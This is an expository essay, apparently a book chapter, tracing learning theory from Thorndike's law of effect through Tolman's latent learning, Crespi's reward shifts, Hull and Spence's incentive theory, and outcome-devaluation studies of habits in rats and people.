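In 1898 Thorndike wrote that "pleasure" stamped in the successful impulse. By 1911 he had defined satisfying and annoying states of affairs by behaviour. An animal "does nothing to avoid" a satisfying state and often acts to reach or keep it, while it commonly avoids and abandons an annoying one. An observer can apply these definitions without knowing what the animal feels. Postman therefore described Thorndike's principle as a law of effect, not of affect, the psychologists' word for feeling.

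Later Thorndike moved even further from pleasure. He suggested that a satisfier sets off a confirming reaction in the nervous system, which he called the O.K. reaction, and that it is independent of sensory pleasure. He repeatedly denied that he was a hedonist, although McDougall classed him as one. Other learning theorists willingly accepted the label. O. H. Mowrer, for example, held that satisfaction, pleasure and the reduction of a drive such as hunger are the same thing. Postman points out that this still differed from the older hedonism. Classical hedonists thought pleasure was the motive for acting, whereas Mowrer thought the motive was tension or discomfort, and that pleasure came when the tension fell and helped the animal learn.

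Leonard Troland, who had called his own theory a hedonism of the past, tried to say where in the body the strengthening begins. He sorted sense organs by their biological role. Those he called beneceptors respond to conditions that have generally been good for the individual or the species, such as the sweetness of ripe food. Nociceptors respond to harmful conditions such as a burn or a cut. The eyes and ears mostly respond to neither kind of condition. Stimulating a beneceptor makes the connections then active in the cortex conduct more readily, while stimulating a nociceptor makes them conduct less readily.

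Suppose the woman from the bakery bites into a sweet roll on her first visit. The taste strengthens the connections active in her brain at that moment, including any still active from her decision to enter the shop. On Troland's hypothesis, the same strengthening makes the moment pleasant. The theory therefore ties pleasure closely to learning, but the receptors cause both. It also depends on Spencer's evolutionary argument to explain why sweetness strengthens connections and burns weaken them.

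### How a reward can strengthen an act that is already over

Critics found it odd that an effect could strengthen the response that led to it. By the time the cat eats the fish, it has stopped clawing the loop, and the pleasure can't change a movement that is already finished.

Thorndike answered that the movement leaves traces in the nervous system after it is over. The fish acts on the physiological activity that remains from the clawing. Clark Hull, who built a theory of learning around a version of the law, likewise supposed that the nervous activity started by a stimulus continues for a short time after the stimulus stops. This removes the logical difficulty and fits Thorndike's expectation that long delays prevent learning, because the trace would have faded by the time the reward came.

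Others held that the consequence changes how the situation affects the animal next time. H. L. Hollingworth gave the example of a burned child who avoids the fire. In his view, the pain makes the child meet a flame with fear instead of curiosity, but does nothing to his earlier movement. This is plausible, but it makes the child's present fear part of the explanation, which adds something like a hedonism of the present to the hedonism of the past. He may also be afraid because he expects to be burned.

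B. F. Skinner thought the puzzle came from a careless way of speaking. A reward makes responses of the same kind more probable in future. It does not strengthen the particular response that came before it, which is already over. Postman similarly observed that we can measure an effect only by what the animal does the next time. He added that nobody knew enough about nerve cells to say how the change came about.

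This removes the need for backward causation but leaves a question about long delays. A trace that lasts for seconds might connect a cat's clawing with its fish, but it can't connect Monday's work with Friday's wages. Postman mentions that people, and animals to a lesser extent, may bridge such gaps with symbols. A labourer can remember on Friday what he is being paid for, and on Monday he can think ahead to his wages. The law of effect may still explain how he learned to remember and think ahead in this way, but traces alone would not explain why he works.

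### Whether the law is circular

The law of effect doesn't explain why the cat keeps clawing the loop if our only evidence that clawing led to something satisfying is that the cat kept clawing. Postman gave a hostile version of the law, "The animal does what it does because it does it", but admitted that this was probably not entirely fair.

Thorndike already had a partial defence. We can observe what an animal approaches and avoids in its ordinary life before we use any of those things to teach it. The law then predicts that whatever the animal approaches will also strengthen the responses that lead to it, and that prediction could prove false.

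*On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (Meehl, 1950) argued that the law need not be circular even if we define a reinforcer by its effect on learning. Meehl imagined a Martian who knows nothing about pleasure or need and watches a hungry rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. Turning right brings the rat closer to a green wall, slightly closer to the North Pole, and within reach of a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these consequences one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter. He can now call sunflower seeds a reinforcer, which so far means only that they strengthen this one response.

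Next the experimenter tries the seeds elsewhere and finds that a hungry rat will also learn to press levers, pull chains and roll marbles for them. This is a real discovery, because the seeds might have worked only for right turns. Meehl's Weak Law of Effect says that every reinforcer works in this way for any response the animal can learn. His Strong Law says that all learned strengthening requires such a reinforcer. Both laws could be false, so neither is true by definition.

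Meehl allowed exceptions as long as the experimenter could identify the competing response. He thought, for example, that it would be nearly impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room, put it in a box and come back for food, because the cat would eat the liver. A determined defender could invent a competing response for every failure, so Meehl required independent evidence for it. The same requirement applies to hidden rewards that someone might invoke to save the Strong Law.

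Meehl's argument shows that the law of effect is not circular. It also suggests a way to test explanations like Troland's account of Joan of Arc. If certain past events strengthened her choices, events of the same kind should also strengthen other behaviour.

The drawback is that the theory no longer refers to pleasure at all. Meehl declined to define reinforcers by feelings of satisfaction, partly because people can have motives they are unaware of and partly because rats can't report their feelings. He accepted that almost anything might turn out to be a reinforcer, including the click of an empty food dispenser. One colleague's early results suggested that the click might work even on rats that had never heard it with food. If the rats did learn to produce the click, the law would hold whether or not they enjoyed it.

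### Reward and punishment

The law originally held that pleasure stamped responses in and pain stamped them out. Thorndike gave up the second half after a long series of experiments, mostly with people. A typical subject chose among several answers and heard "Right" or "Wrong", and sometimes a wrong answer also brought a small fine or an electric shock. With five possible answers, Thorndike expected a subject to repeat any given answer 20 per cent of the time by chance. He found that "Right" made people much more likely to repeat an answer, but "Wrong" did little or nothing to stop them. He concluded that merely giving an answer strengthened it more than the punishment weakened it, and that punishment worked indirectly, if at all, by making people try something else that might then earn a reward.

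The chance rate of 20 per cent may be too low a baseline, because people have favourite answers and may repeat them more often than chance whatever happens afterwards. Some experimenters instead compared results with how often subjects repeated an answer when they heard no verdict, and found that "Wrong" weakened answers about as much as "Right" strengthened them. Thorndike's associates also allowed for favourite answers and still found no weakening. J. M. Stephens showed that "Wrong" clearly weakened answers that people were strongly inclined to give, but an answer that hardly anyone would repeat anyway can't get much weaker.

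There is also some doubt about whether these subjects were punished at all, since the answers were arbitrary and nobody had reason to feel stupid for missing one. Postman thought that "Wrong" might simply have been a cue to guess again. Edward Tolman and his colleagues went further, arguing that rewards and even shocks can work by informing the learner which response is correct. Postman also cites a good deal of evidence that stronger punishments do affect learning. Thorndike's results are good evidence that people learn less from a mild "Wrong" than from a "Right" in his kind of task, but they don't support his broader conclusion that punishment cannot directly weaken behaviour.

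Bentham held that pleasure and pain together govern us. If Thorndike was even partly right, pain influences habits much less than pleasure does. Avoiding pain might still be a stronger aim than gaining pleasure. A man who has been bitten by a dog may go to great lengths to avoid it, and his efforts are easier to understand as an attempt to avoid pain than as the result of a weakened tendency to walk past the dog's gate.

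### Skinner on purpose

Skinner thought past consequences could entirely replace purposes in explaining behaviour. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he argued that people act because of the consequences that followed similar behaviour before, not because of those that will follow. He compared this with how natural selection explains a spider's web. The spider builds its web because webs caught flies for earlier spiders, which survived and reproduced, rather than because the web will catch flies. A person's habits similarly look designed for the future because their past consequences selected them.

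Skinner gave the example of a man looking for his glasses. We say that the man opens drawers and lifts up newspapers because his purpose is to find them. Skinner restated this without treating the unfound glasses as a cause: the man has lost his glasses, has found them before by behaving in this way, and will stop when he finds them.

Skinner was right that the man learned to search because searching has worked. It is less clear what makes one search similar to another. Suppose the man is staying with a friend for the first time. He looks on the bedside table, in the bathroom and under a cushion he has never lifted before, where he was reading last night. We see at once that lifting the cushion is like searching the drawers and newspapers at home, because we know that he wants his glasses and thinks they may be there. If Skinner can't use that description, he has to find some other feature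 that the movements share.

Now suppose the friend calls from the kitchen, "You left them in the car." The man stops searching the house and goes outside, although he has never found his glasses in a car. Skinner could point out that acting on what people tell us has often been rewarded, and that may be why the man listens. But the same history would have sent him to the shed if the friend had said "shed". To explain why he goes to the car rather than the shed, we have to say something about what he now believes and what he is trying to find.

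## Whether animals act on an expected reward

The man looking for his glasses went out to the car as soon as his friend told him where they were. An experimenter can't tell a rat where its food is, but can change what the rat has reason to expect and see what it does next. If reward only stamps in responses, as the law of effect holds, a change of reward should alter behaviour gradually, as the animal repeats each response and the new reward either strengthens it or doesn't. If the animal acts on an expectation, its behaviour should change as soon as the expectation does.

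Sudden improvement alone doesn't show that an animal acts on an expected reward, because Thorndike thought a single success could explain it when the act was very simple. Better evidence would be an animal that refused a reward it normally accepts because it had reason to expect a different one, or that suddenly did better at a long series of choices after finding food only at the end.

### The monkey and the lettuce

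In 1928 O. L. Tinklepaugh, a psychologist at Berkeley, described what monkeys did when they found a different food from the one they had seen hidden. A monkey watched him put a piece of banana under one of two cups. He then blocked her view with a board, and after a delay he let her choose a cup. On some trials he replaced the banana with lettuce while the board was up.

One monkey rushed to the correct cup, picked it up and reached for the food, but dropped her hand without touching the lettuce. She looked behind the board and examined the cup inside and out. Sometimes she shrieked at the people in the room. She then walked off to a window and left the lettuce on the floor unless she was very hungry.

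Monkeys that had seen Tinklepaugh hide lettuce took it and ate it. The monkey's reaction therefore depended on what she had seen him hide as well as on what she found. She also had no chance to learn the reaction gradually, since she had never been rewarded for refusing lettuce or searching an empty cup.

The monkey may have refused the lettuce because it looked worse after she had seen a banana, but that would not explain why she searched the cup. The main weakness of the evidence is that it consists of descriptions of a few animals, and some of the words, such as "anger", are interpretations. M. H. Elliott found something similar in rats that year by counting errors. His rats got bran mash at the end of a maze for nine days and sunflower seeds from the tenth day. After the change, they made more errors than rats that had got sunflower seeds from the beginning.

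### Learning a maze without food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published a study in 1930 of what rats learn in a maze when there is no food at the end. The maze had fourteen choice points, each with one path that led on and one dead end. Hungry rats ran it once a day. One group found food in the goal box every day, another never did, and a third found none until the eleventh day. The unrewarded rats ate later, away from the maze.

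The rats that always found food made fewer and fewer errors, while the unrewarded rats improved only a little. The third group's errors fell sharply after it found food on day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook account of the data, these rats did as well from day 12 on as the rats that had always found food. Psychologists call this latent learning, meaning learning that does not show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it. In the same study, Tolman and Honzik removed the food from a maze where rats had been finding it, and the rats' errors soon increased.

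One meal seems unlikely to have stamped in so many correct turns. On the eleventh run the rats still entered dead ends, and the food followed those mistakes as well as the correct turns. A defender of the law of effect can point out that the correct turn came last at each choice point and so was closer to the food. But the early turns still came long before the meal, and Thorndike himself expected long delays to prevent learning.

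The experiment doesn't show that the rats had learned without any reward. The unrewarded groups improved slightly before there was any food, so something may already have been favouring the correct turns. Perhaps the rats liked being lifted out at the end. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and criticised the persistent claims that these experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary and that behavioural theories cannot explain the results. Tolman and Honzik also took two of the three groups in their comparison from a companion study, a design flaw that textbooks rarely mention.

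Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt tried a simpler version, using a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. In one experiment, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ran to both ends for several days. When Spence and Lippitt later made some hungry and others thirsty, the hungry rats tended to go straight to the food and the thirsty ones to the water. In another experiment, the rats were thirsty throughout training and learned to run to the water. When they were later hungry instead, they kept going to the water side, although they had seen food on the other side.

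A theory of expectation has to explain both results. Tolman thought that a strong need narrows what an animal learns, which is plausible but easy to propose once the results are known. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an older experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored a maze beforehand while others only got used to confinement. This difference considerably affected how they learned once there was a reward. Latent learning happens, but animals that pass food don't always learn where it is.

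### What leads to what

Tolman concluded that a rat in a maze learns what leads to what. It learns, for example, that a left turn at one point leads to a long alley, and that the alley leads to the goal box. The rat doesn't need food to learn this, though food gives it a reason to use the knowledge and may draw its attention to parts of the maze. On this view, the rats in the third group knew much of the maze by day 10 but had no reason to hurry through it.

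Edward Tolman and his colleagues Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish tried to define an expectation by what an animal would do. They proposed that a rat expects food at a certain place if, when it is hungry and finds its learned path to the food blocked, it will take whichever of several other paths points directly to that place. They tested this in 1946 with rats that had learned a roundabout route to food. When they blocked the route and opened a fan of new paths, more rats chose a path pointing close to the food than any other path, though no rat had ever earned food by running along it. However, there had been a lamp near the food, so the rats may have been heading for the light.

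The definition lets us attribute an expectation to a rat without knowing what goes on in its mind. That may have been all Tolman wanted. In 1948 he compared the rat's brain to a control room where incoming signals become a tentative map, and contrasted this with his opponents' telephone switchboard, which simply connects each signal to a response. Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the map was a metaphor for the causes of behaviour and that Tolman did not mean a real picture of the maze in the rat's head. *Ambivalent Tolman* agrees that reading his "purpose" and "expectation" in the terms of modern cognitive psychology is anachronistic, but attributes some of the confusion to Tolman's ambiguous prose.

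Hedonism of the future requires a real expectation of pleasure. A rat that satisfies Tolman's definition of expectation behaves as if it expects food, but we need a further argument to conclude that it has a thought about food, and another to conclude that the thought is about pleasure.

Edwin Guthrie complained that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought" at the choice point, because knowing where food is doesn't by itself make an animal move. Tolman could answer that a hungry rat that expects food to the left will go left, but this adds a rule connecting expectations and needs to actions, and he was slow to state one precisely. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, Skinner objected that if we say an animal acts because it expects food, we then have "the task of accounting for expectancy".

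Skinner was right that we have to explain how the rat came to expect food, but the expectation can still explain what the rat does. Similarly, a driver's belief that a bridge is closed can explain why she takes a detour, whether she got that belief from a sign or the radio.

According to Postman, J. M. Stephens observed that an animal may stumble on something valuable that it did not expect and still repeat what it did. A confirmed expectation can't have strengthened the response in that case. The first escapes of Thorndike's cats are probably examples.

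### More food and less food

In 1942 Leo Crespi trained hungry rats to run along a straight runway for 1, 16 or 256 small pellets of food. The rats that got more food ran faster. After about twenty runs he gave all of them 16 pellets, and those that had been getting 256 slowed down. This result is especially hard for the law of effect to explain, because the rats were still getting a reward when they slowed down.

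After the switch to 16 pellets, the rats that had been getting 256 slowed down within a few runs and became slower than rats that had been trained on 16 from the start. The rats that had been getting 1 pellet sped up and became faster than the rats trained on 16 from the start. Crespi called the first change depression and the second elation.

Sixteen pellets are satisfying to a hungry rat by Thorndike's behavioural test, since the rat eats them and does nothing to avoid them. Each meal should therefore have strengthened the running, or at least not weakened it. Yet the rats that had been getting 256 pellets ran more slowly after the change to 16. This is much easier to explain if their speed depended on how the 16 pellets compared with what past meals had led them to expect.

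The evidence for elation is weaker. Spence objected that Crespi had not kept running his comparison groups after the change (Di Lollo and Lumsden, 1962, *The Crespi Effect*). Rats usually get faster with practice, so the rats that went from 1 pellet to 16 may have run faster than the comparison groups partly because they had practised more. This doesn't explain the depression, since extra practice should also have made the rats whose reward was reduced run faster. Later experimenters often found the depression and only occasionally found the elation.

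### Hull and Spence's reply

Clark Hull, at Yale, wanted to explain such results without saying that rats expect anything. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes his method: he used quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive, tied each to observable events, and hoped to calculate how likely an animal was to make each response on each trial. In his theory of 1943, a larger reward produced a stronger habit. Habits grow slowly, though, and a strong one should not collapse because a meal is smaller. After Crespi's experiment, Hull made incentive a separate quantity that could change quickly. Leaving out some details, his later formula was

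*E* = *H* × *D* × *K*

where *E* is the tendency to respond, *H* is the strength of the habit, *D* is drive, such as hunger, and *K* is incentive. Spence preferred to add drive and incentive:

*E* = *H* × (*D* + *K*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat has a habit strength of 0.8 and a drive of 1, and that getting more food raises its incentive from 0.1 to 0.9. On Spence's formula, its tendency to run rises from 0.88 to 1.52, although its habit has not changed. On Hull's formula, a rat with no incentive would not run, whereas on Spence's, hunger and habit could still make it run.

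Hull and Spence explained incentive by conditioning, so the term is not just another name for expectation. When a rat eats in the goal box, the sight and smell of the box become connected with eating. The start of the runway looks and smells a little like the goal box, so after some meals it also begins to set off part of the eating response. The rat can't eat there, but it can salivate, lick or make small chewing movements as it runs. Hull called this fragment of eating the fractional anticipatory goal response. The sensations it produces excite the rat and can also become connected with particular movements. So the rat runs faster, or turns one way instead of the other, because it is repeating part of its response to past meals.

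On this theory, when the woman walking to the bakery turns into the street, her mouth waters, and this makes her walk faster. She doesn't need to think about the bread. The theory resembles McDougall's mechanical hedonism of the present, in which a current feeling prolongs an activity without being its goal. However, Hull and Spence needed only the response and its sensations, whether or not they were pleasant.

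The theory can also explain latent learning up to a point. Suppose a rat has never found food in the maze, and its habit strength is 0.5 for the correct turn and 0.4 for the wrong one. If its drive is 1 and its incentive is 0, its tendencies to make the two turns differ by 0.1. If one meal raises the incentive to 1, the difference doubles to 0.2, so the rat should make fewer errors. This explains why food could reveal a preference that had hardly shown before. It is less clear that one meal could raise incentive so much at choice points far from the goal box.

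The effects of changing the amount of food are also difficult to explain only by practice at eating. According to *Magnitude of reward in selective learning*, Hull's and Spence's account implies that a large reward should strengthen the anticipatory response faster, because the animal eats more on each trial, but that animals on a small reward should eventually catch up. The running speeds of the study's control groups did seem to be converging. But animals switched to a 20-milligram reward ran slower than controls, and animals switched to 97 milligrams ran faster. Abram Amsel later added that an animal that anticipates food and doesn't get it becomes frustrated, and comes to anticipate the frustration too. This explains the slowing better, but gives anticipation an even larger role.

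If salivating or licking causes the running, it should reliably come first. Researchers did find some of these responses before animals reached the food, but the responses did not track the running closely enough to support this explanation. In 1967 Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon concluded that nobody had identified an outward conditioned response that was necessary for such changes in behaviour. A defender can propose that the anticipatory response occurs in the brain and need not involve the mouth, but then it is harder to say how the response differs from an expectation.

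The behavior of Tinklepaugh's monkey helps show what would remain of the disagreement. General excitement might bring her to the cup faster, but it wouldn't make her refuse lettuce and search for something else. To explain that, Hull and Spence would need a separate anticipatory response for banana, one that lettuce did not satisfy. If such responses also guided an animal to each food's location, they would explain most of what Tolman wanted expectations to explain.

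Hull and Spence were still right that an animal's anticipation comes from its past experience. Tolman could accept this, since his rats learned from earlier runs what was in the goal box. Past reward can therefore explain why a rat expects food, and that expectation explains why it runs now. Troland had already allowed that the same could be true of people.

### Food or the pleasure of food

These experiments are good evidence that an animal's behavior can depend on a particular outcome it has reason to expect, but they are not evidence that the outcome it wants is pleasure. When Tinklepaugh's monkey searched the cup, she seemed to be looking for a banana. A hedonist can reply that she wanted the pleasure of eating one and that the banana was the only way to get it; either desire would have led her to search the cup.

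Crespi's terms "elation" and "depression" give hedonism little support, because they describe running speeds. Even if the rats really were disappointed by 16 pellets, that wouldn't show that they had wanted pleasure. Someone who wants to win a race is unhappy when she loses, but she may not have run in order to feel happy.

A more useful experiment would replace the banana with another food that the monkey liked equally well, such as a grape. On Kant's version of hedonism, she should eat the grape as readily as the banana. If she ignored the grape and kept searching, that would count against hedonism, though she might only be puzzled about where the banana had gone. If she ate the grape at once, she might have wanted pleasure or just something sweet.

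## What happens when a reward loses its value

If the woman who walks to the bakery each morning keeps going for a few days after the bread has gone bad, she probably isn't going for the bread. Around 1980 psychologists at Cambridge found a way to run the same test on rats, called outcome devaluation. Experimenters make a reward unattractive away from the task, then check whether the animal still works for it.

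A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, it eats some pellets and the experimenter injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few rounds of this, the rat eats far fewer pellets. The experimenter then puts it back with the lever and counts its presses, but delivers no pellets.

Thorndike's law of effect predicts that the rat will press as much as before. Pellets strengthened the connection between the lever and pressing, and the illness didn't weaken it, because the rat wasn't pressing anything when it fell ill. If the rat presses to get something it expects to enjoy, as a hedonist of the future would say, it should press less from the start. But it should also press less if it wanted the pellets for themselves and no longer does, so this test, like Tinklepaugh's, can't distinguish a desire for food from a desire for pleasure.

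The final test has to be unrewarded. If pellets still came, the rat would press, taste something that now disgusts it and press less next time. That drop would be due to punishment, which can suppress even a response that doesn't depend on expecting the food. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats whose pressing was unaffected by devaluation when no food came, but fell once pressing delivered the nauseating food.

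Adams and Dickinson reported the first experiments of this kind in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Rats that had become ill after eating the pellets pressed the lever less than rats that had become ill at other times. Pressing had never led to anything bad, so the first group could not have learned this at the lever. They must have connected pressing with pellets, which they no longer found attractive.

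Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* tested each mouse twice, after 45 minutes with either the flavour it had worked for or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on the other. Since they had eaten about as much both times, fullness alone doesn't explain the difference.

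In Robert Rescorla's experiments of the early 1990s, rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, in the same box. When he made them ill after one of the foods, they cut back mainly on the action that had earned it. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation a follower of Hull and Spence could give, that the sight of the box used to excite the rats by setting off a fragment of eating and no longer did so after the illness. Less excitement in general should have reduced both actions.

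### Actions and habits

In 1982 Adams reported that the effect of devaluing the food depended on how much the rats had trained. Rats that had made a hundred rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had made five hundred pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food, even though both devalued groups would hardly eat it.

These results gave psychologists a working distinction between two kinds of behaviour. An action is goal-directed if the animal does it because it knows the action leads to a certain outcome and now wants that outcome. A habit is a response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains the difference in terms of memory: the animal has the goal in mind when it performs a goal-directed action, but not when it performs a habit. Past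 reward produced both kinds of behaviour. The rat that had made five hundred presses resembles the man John Stuart Mill described, who wills from habit what he no longer desires.

The devaluation test detects goal-directed action directly but identifies a habit only by elimination. An animal that keeps pressing after devaluation may be responding from habit, but it may also never have learned which response earns which food, or it may still want the food.

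It is also unclear how much training turns an action into a habit. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, which simulates the same three steps by changing a reward from 1 to −1, says that many studies replicated Adams's finding. But the title of Rescorla and Colwill (1985) states the opposite: *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats trained to press for alcohol still pressed less when they had just had some, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. Over that time, some rats became less sensitive to devaluation and others became more sensitive.

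Dickinson proposed that whether an action becomes a habit depends on whether the animal notices that its effort changes how much reward it gets. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses faster eats more. On an interval schedule, a press earns food only after some time has passed, so beyond a modest rate extra presses earn almost nothing. Habits form more readily on interval schedules. A long-trained rat also presses at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what would happen if it pressed less. The same idea explains why rats that can choose between two responses stay goal-directed even after long training, since they keep experiencing what happens when they leave out one of the responses.

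Dickinson's account explains well why the number of presses alone doesn't determine whether a rat responds to devaluation, but it doesn't cover everything. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats on an interval schedule that ignored devaluation after two sessions and after eight, and responded to it only after sixteen. On Dickinson's account, the rats with the least training should have been the goal-directed ones. The situation also matters. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the box at the start of each trial, and rats that responded to devaluation after one session stopped doing so within a few more. A sudden, reliable signal seems to set off a response easily by itself.

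### The rat that has to taste it again

Adams and Dickinson made their rats ill several times, and the repetition mattered. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes what Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found when they made rats ill only once. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and were then injected with lithium chloride. Those injected straight afterwards developed an aversion to the sugar water, while those injected after a delay did not. In the unrewarded test, the rats with the aversion pressed as much as the others. They pressed less only if they had drunk some sugar water between the illness and the test.

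If the rats had learned from the illness that sugar water made them ill, one pairing should have been enough. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the illness had left a connection the rats were unaware of until they tasted the sugar water again and found it disgusting. They called this second step incentive learning, in which an animal learns how much it values an outcome by consuming it. The rats in the 1981 experiments could do this during training, because from the second pairing on they were eating a food that had already made them ill.

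Hunger works in a similar way. In 1992 Balleine trained well-fed rats to press for a food that was new to them, then tested them hungry. They pressed more than rats that were still full only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, confirmed that rats trained hungry pressed less when they were less hungry only if they had eaten the pellets in that state before. Under Hull's formula, which multiplies habit by drive, a change in hunger should change the pressing at once.

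In another experiment, Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press for either sugar water or dry pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty. The rats trained with sugar water pressed more, but only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. The rats apparently had to learn from experience that a familiar drink was better than a pellet when they were thirsty.

Rescorla's rats don't fit this pattern. They cut back on the response that had earned the nauseating food even though they had not tasted that food again. Balleine and Dickinson noticed that in their apparatus a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the reward. Their rats pushed the panel less after one illness, without tasting the reward again. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing and pulling were the last things his rats did before reaching the food. Perhaps only earlier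 steps in a sequence depend on incentive learning.

To test this, Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The rats had one session with sugar water as the reward. Eight became ill immediately afterwards and eight became ill six hours later. The next day, the rats whose illness had come right after the session performed the second action less than the others did, but they performed the first just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill right after the session, and half of them then drank sugar water again. This reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

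This supports their explanation of Rescorla's result, though the groups were small and they proposed the explanation after the puzzling result was known. It also suggests that an animal's last step towards food is controlled differently from the steps before it. Balleine and colleagues attribute the last step to a process like Pavlov's conditioning, in which signs of the food directly encourage or discourage approach, an idea Hull and Spence would have recognised. The earlier step seems to depend on the rat's memory of what the sugar water was like.

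Hedonism of the past and hedonism of the future each describe part of what happens when a rat pulls a chain for sugar water. The rat pulls the chain because it wants the sugar water, so it acts for a future outcome. How much it wants the sugar water depends on how the water tasted last time, so the value of that outcome comes from past experience. An unpleasant taste weakens the chain pulling even though the rat was not pulling the chain when it tasted the water. The law of effect does not account for this, because the taste works by changing what the rat thinks the sugar water is worth.

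A rat that has been ill but has not yet tasted the sugar water again will still work for it, even though the drink will disgust it. A hedonist of the future can say that the rat wrongly expects to enjoy the drink. Someone who thinks rats simply want sugar water can say that this rat still wants it, and will stop wanting it after tasting it and being disgusted. The experiments do not support one explanation over the other.

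### How bodily needs reach an animal's goals

An animal has to taste a food again to learn that it no longer wants it, which seems wasteful. Dickinson and Balleine explain this by supposing that the animal has two psychological systems. One consists of reflexes, conditioned responses and habits, and is closely tied to the body's needs. It makes a rat that fell ill after drinking sugar water gag the next time it tastes some. The other consists of something like beliefs and desires. It represents outcomes such as sugar water and what leads to them, so the animal can work out how to get them. But this system doesn't by itself register what the body needs, so it can lead the animal to pursue something harmful.

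On their theory, pleasure and displeasure connect what an animal wants to bodily conditions such as thirst or poisoning. In a passage that Garson quotes, they call conscious feeling a "motivational interface" between the two. When the rat drinks sugar water, it feels its body's reaction as nausea or disgust, and that feeling lowers the value of sugar water as a goal. The rat can then use the new value in any plan that involves sugar water. The same process raises the value of water when a thirsty animal drinks it and enjoys it. Garson uses the theory to defend the view that pleasure reinforces desires that are not themselves desires for pleasure.

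The theory explains why renewed contact with the food matters, and why hunger alone doesn't change what a rat will work for. Its claim about consciousness is less well supported. The experimenters could see whether a rat had tasted the sugar water, but not what the taste felt like. A bodily signal that the rat did not feel could in principle lower the value of the goal equally well, so Dickinson and Balleine need a further reason to think that the connection has to be conscious.

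People also seem able to devalue a food without tasting it again. If someone learns that the restaurant's oysters have poisoned three customers, she can cancel her order without eating one. The theory may be able to explain this. She already knew what food poisoning was like, so the news changed only her belief about what the oysters lead to, not the value she puts on those consequences. That is plausible, and if it is right, we should expect people to need incentive learning mainly for things they value for their own sake, such as a taste. Most devaluation experiments with people have used points, money or threats of a shock, where an announcement is enough.

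### Trying to make habits in people

A 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues was for years the main evidence that repetition turns human actions into habits of this kind. People lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for two snacks, M&Ms and Fritos, each signalled by its own abstract picture. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. They then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back to the keys, which now produced nothing. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, but the three-day group did not.

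de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time. In the first experiment, people pressed a foot pedal to prevent a shock to one wrist or the other. The experimenters then disconnected one of the stimulators and told them so. Responses to the signal for the disconnected shock fell by 74 per cent, and responses to the other signal by 2 per cent. People who had practised 33 times with each signal adjusted about as well as people who had practised twice. The last two experiments copied Tricomi's procedure outside the scanner.

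| What people worked for | People | Less training | More training | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| No loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Coins towards a prize | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
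| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

A Bayes factor of 4 means that the data are four times as probable if training made no difference to the effect of devaluation as if it did. The evidence that training made no difference is moderate in three of the experiments and negligible in the first. In the noise experiment, the evidence slightly favors a difference, but the people with the most practice were no less flexible than those with the least.

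The popcorn experiment ended with a quicker test. Each picture appeared for 0.8 seconds, and people had to press only for the snack they still preferred. In both groups, they pressed about 22 times out of 27 for that snack and fewer than 3 times for the other. Practice had not made the pressing any harder to stop, but it had made it feel more automatic, as the three-day group were more likely to report that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to.

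Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average, with a range from 18 to 254. De Wit's participants were also reminded daily that they need not press for food they didn't want, whereas Tricomi's three-day group had last heard this two days before the test. A noisy scanner may also be stressful enough to stop people thinking about what they are doing.

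Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to find that more training made people less flexible. In both studies, most people in both the shorter- and longer-training groups had not adjusted their pressing after eating their fill. The teams concluded that the task produces habits within a day, so extra training could make no visible difference.

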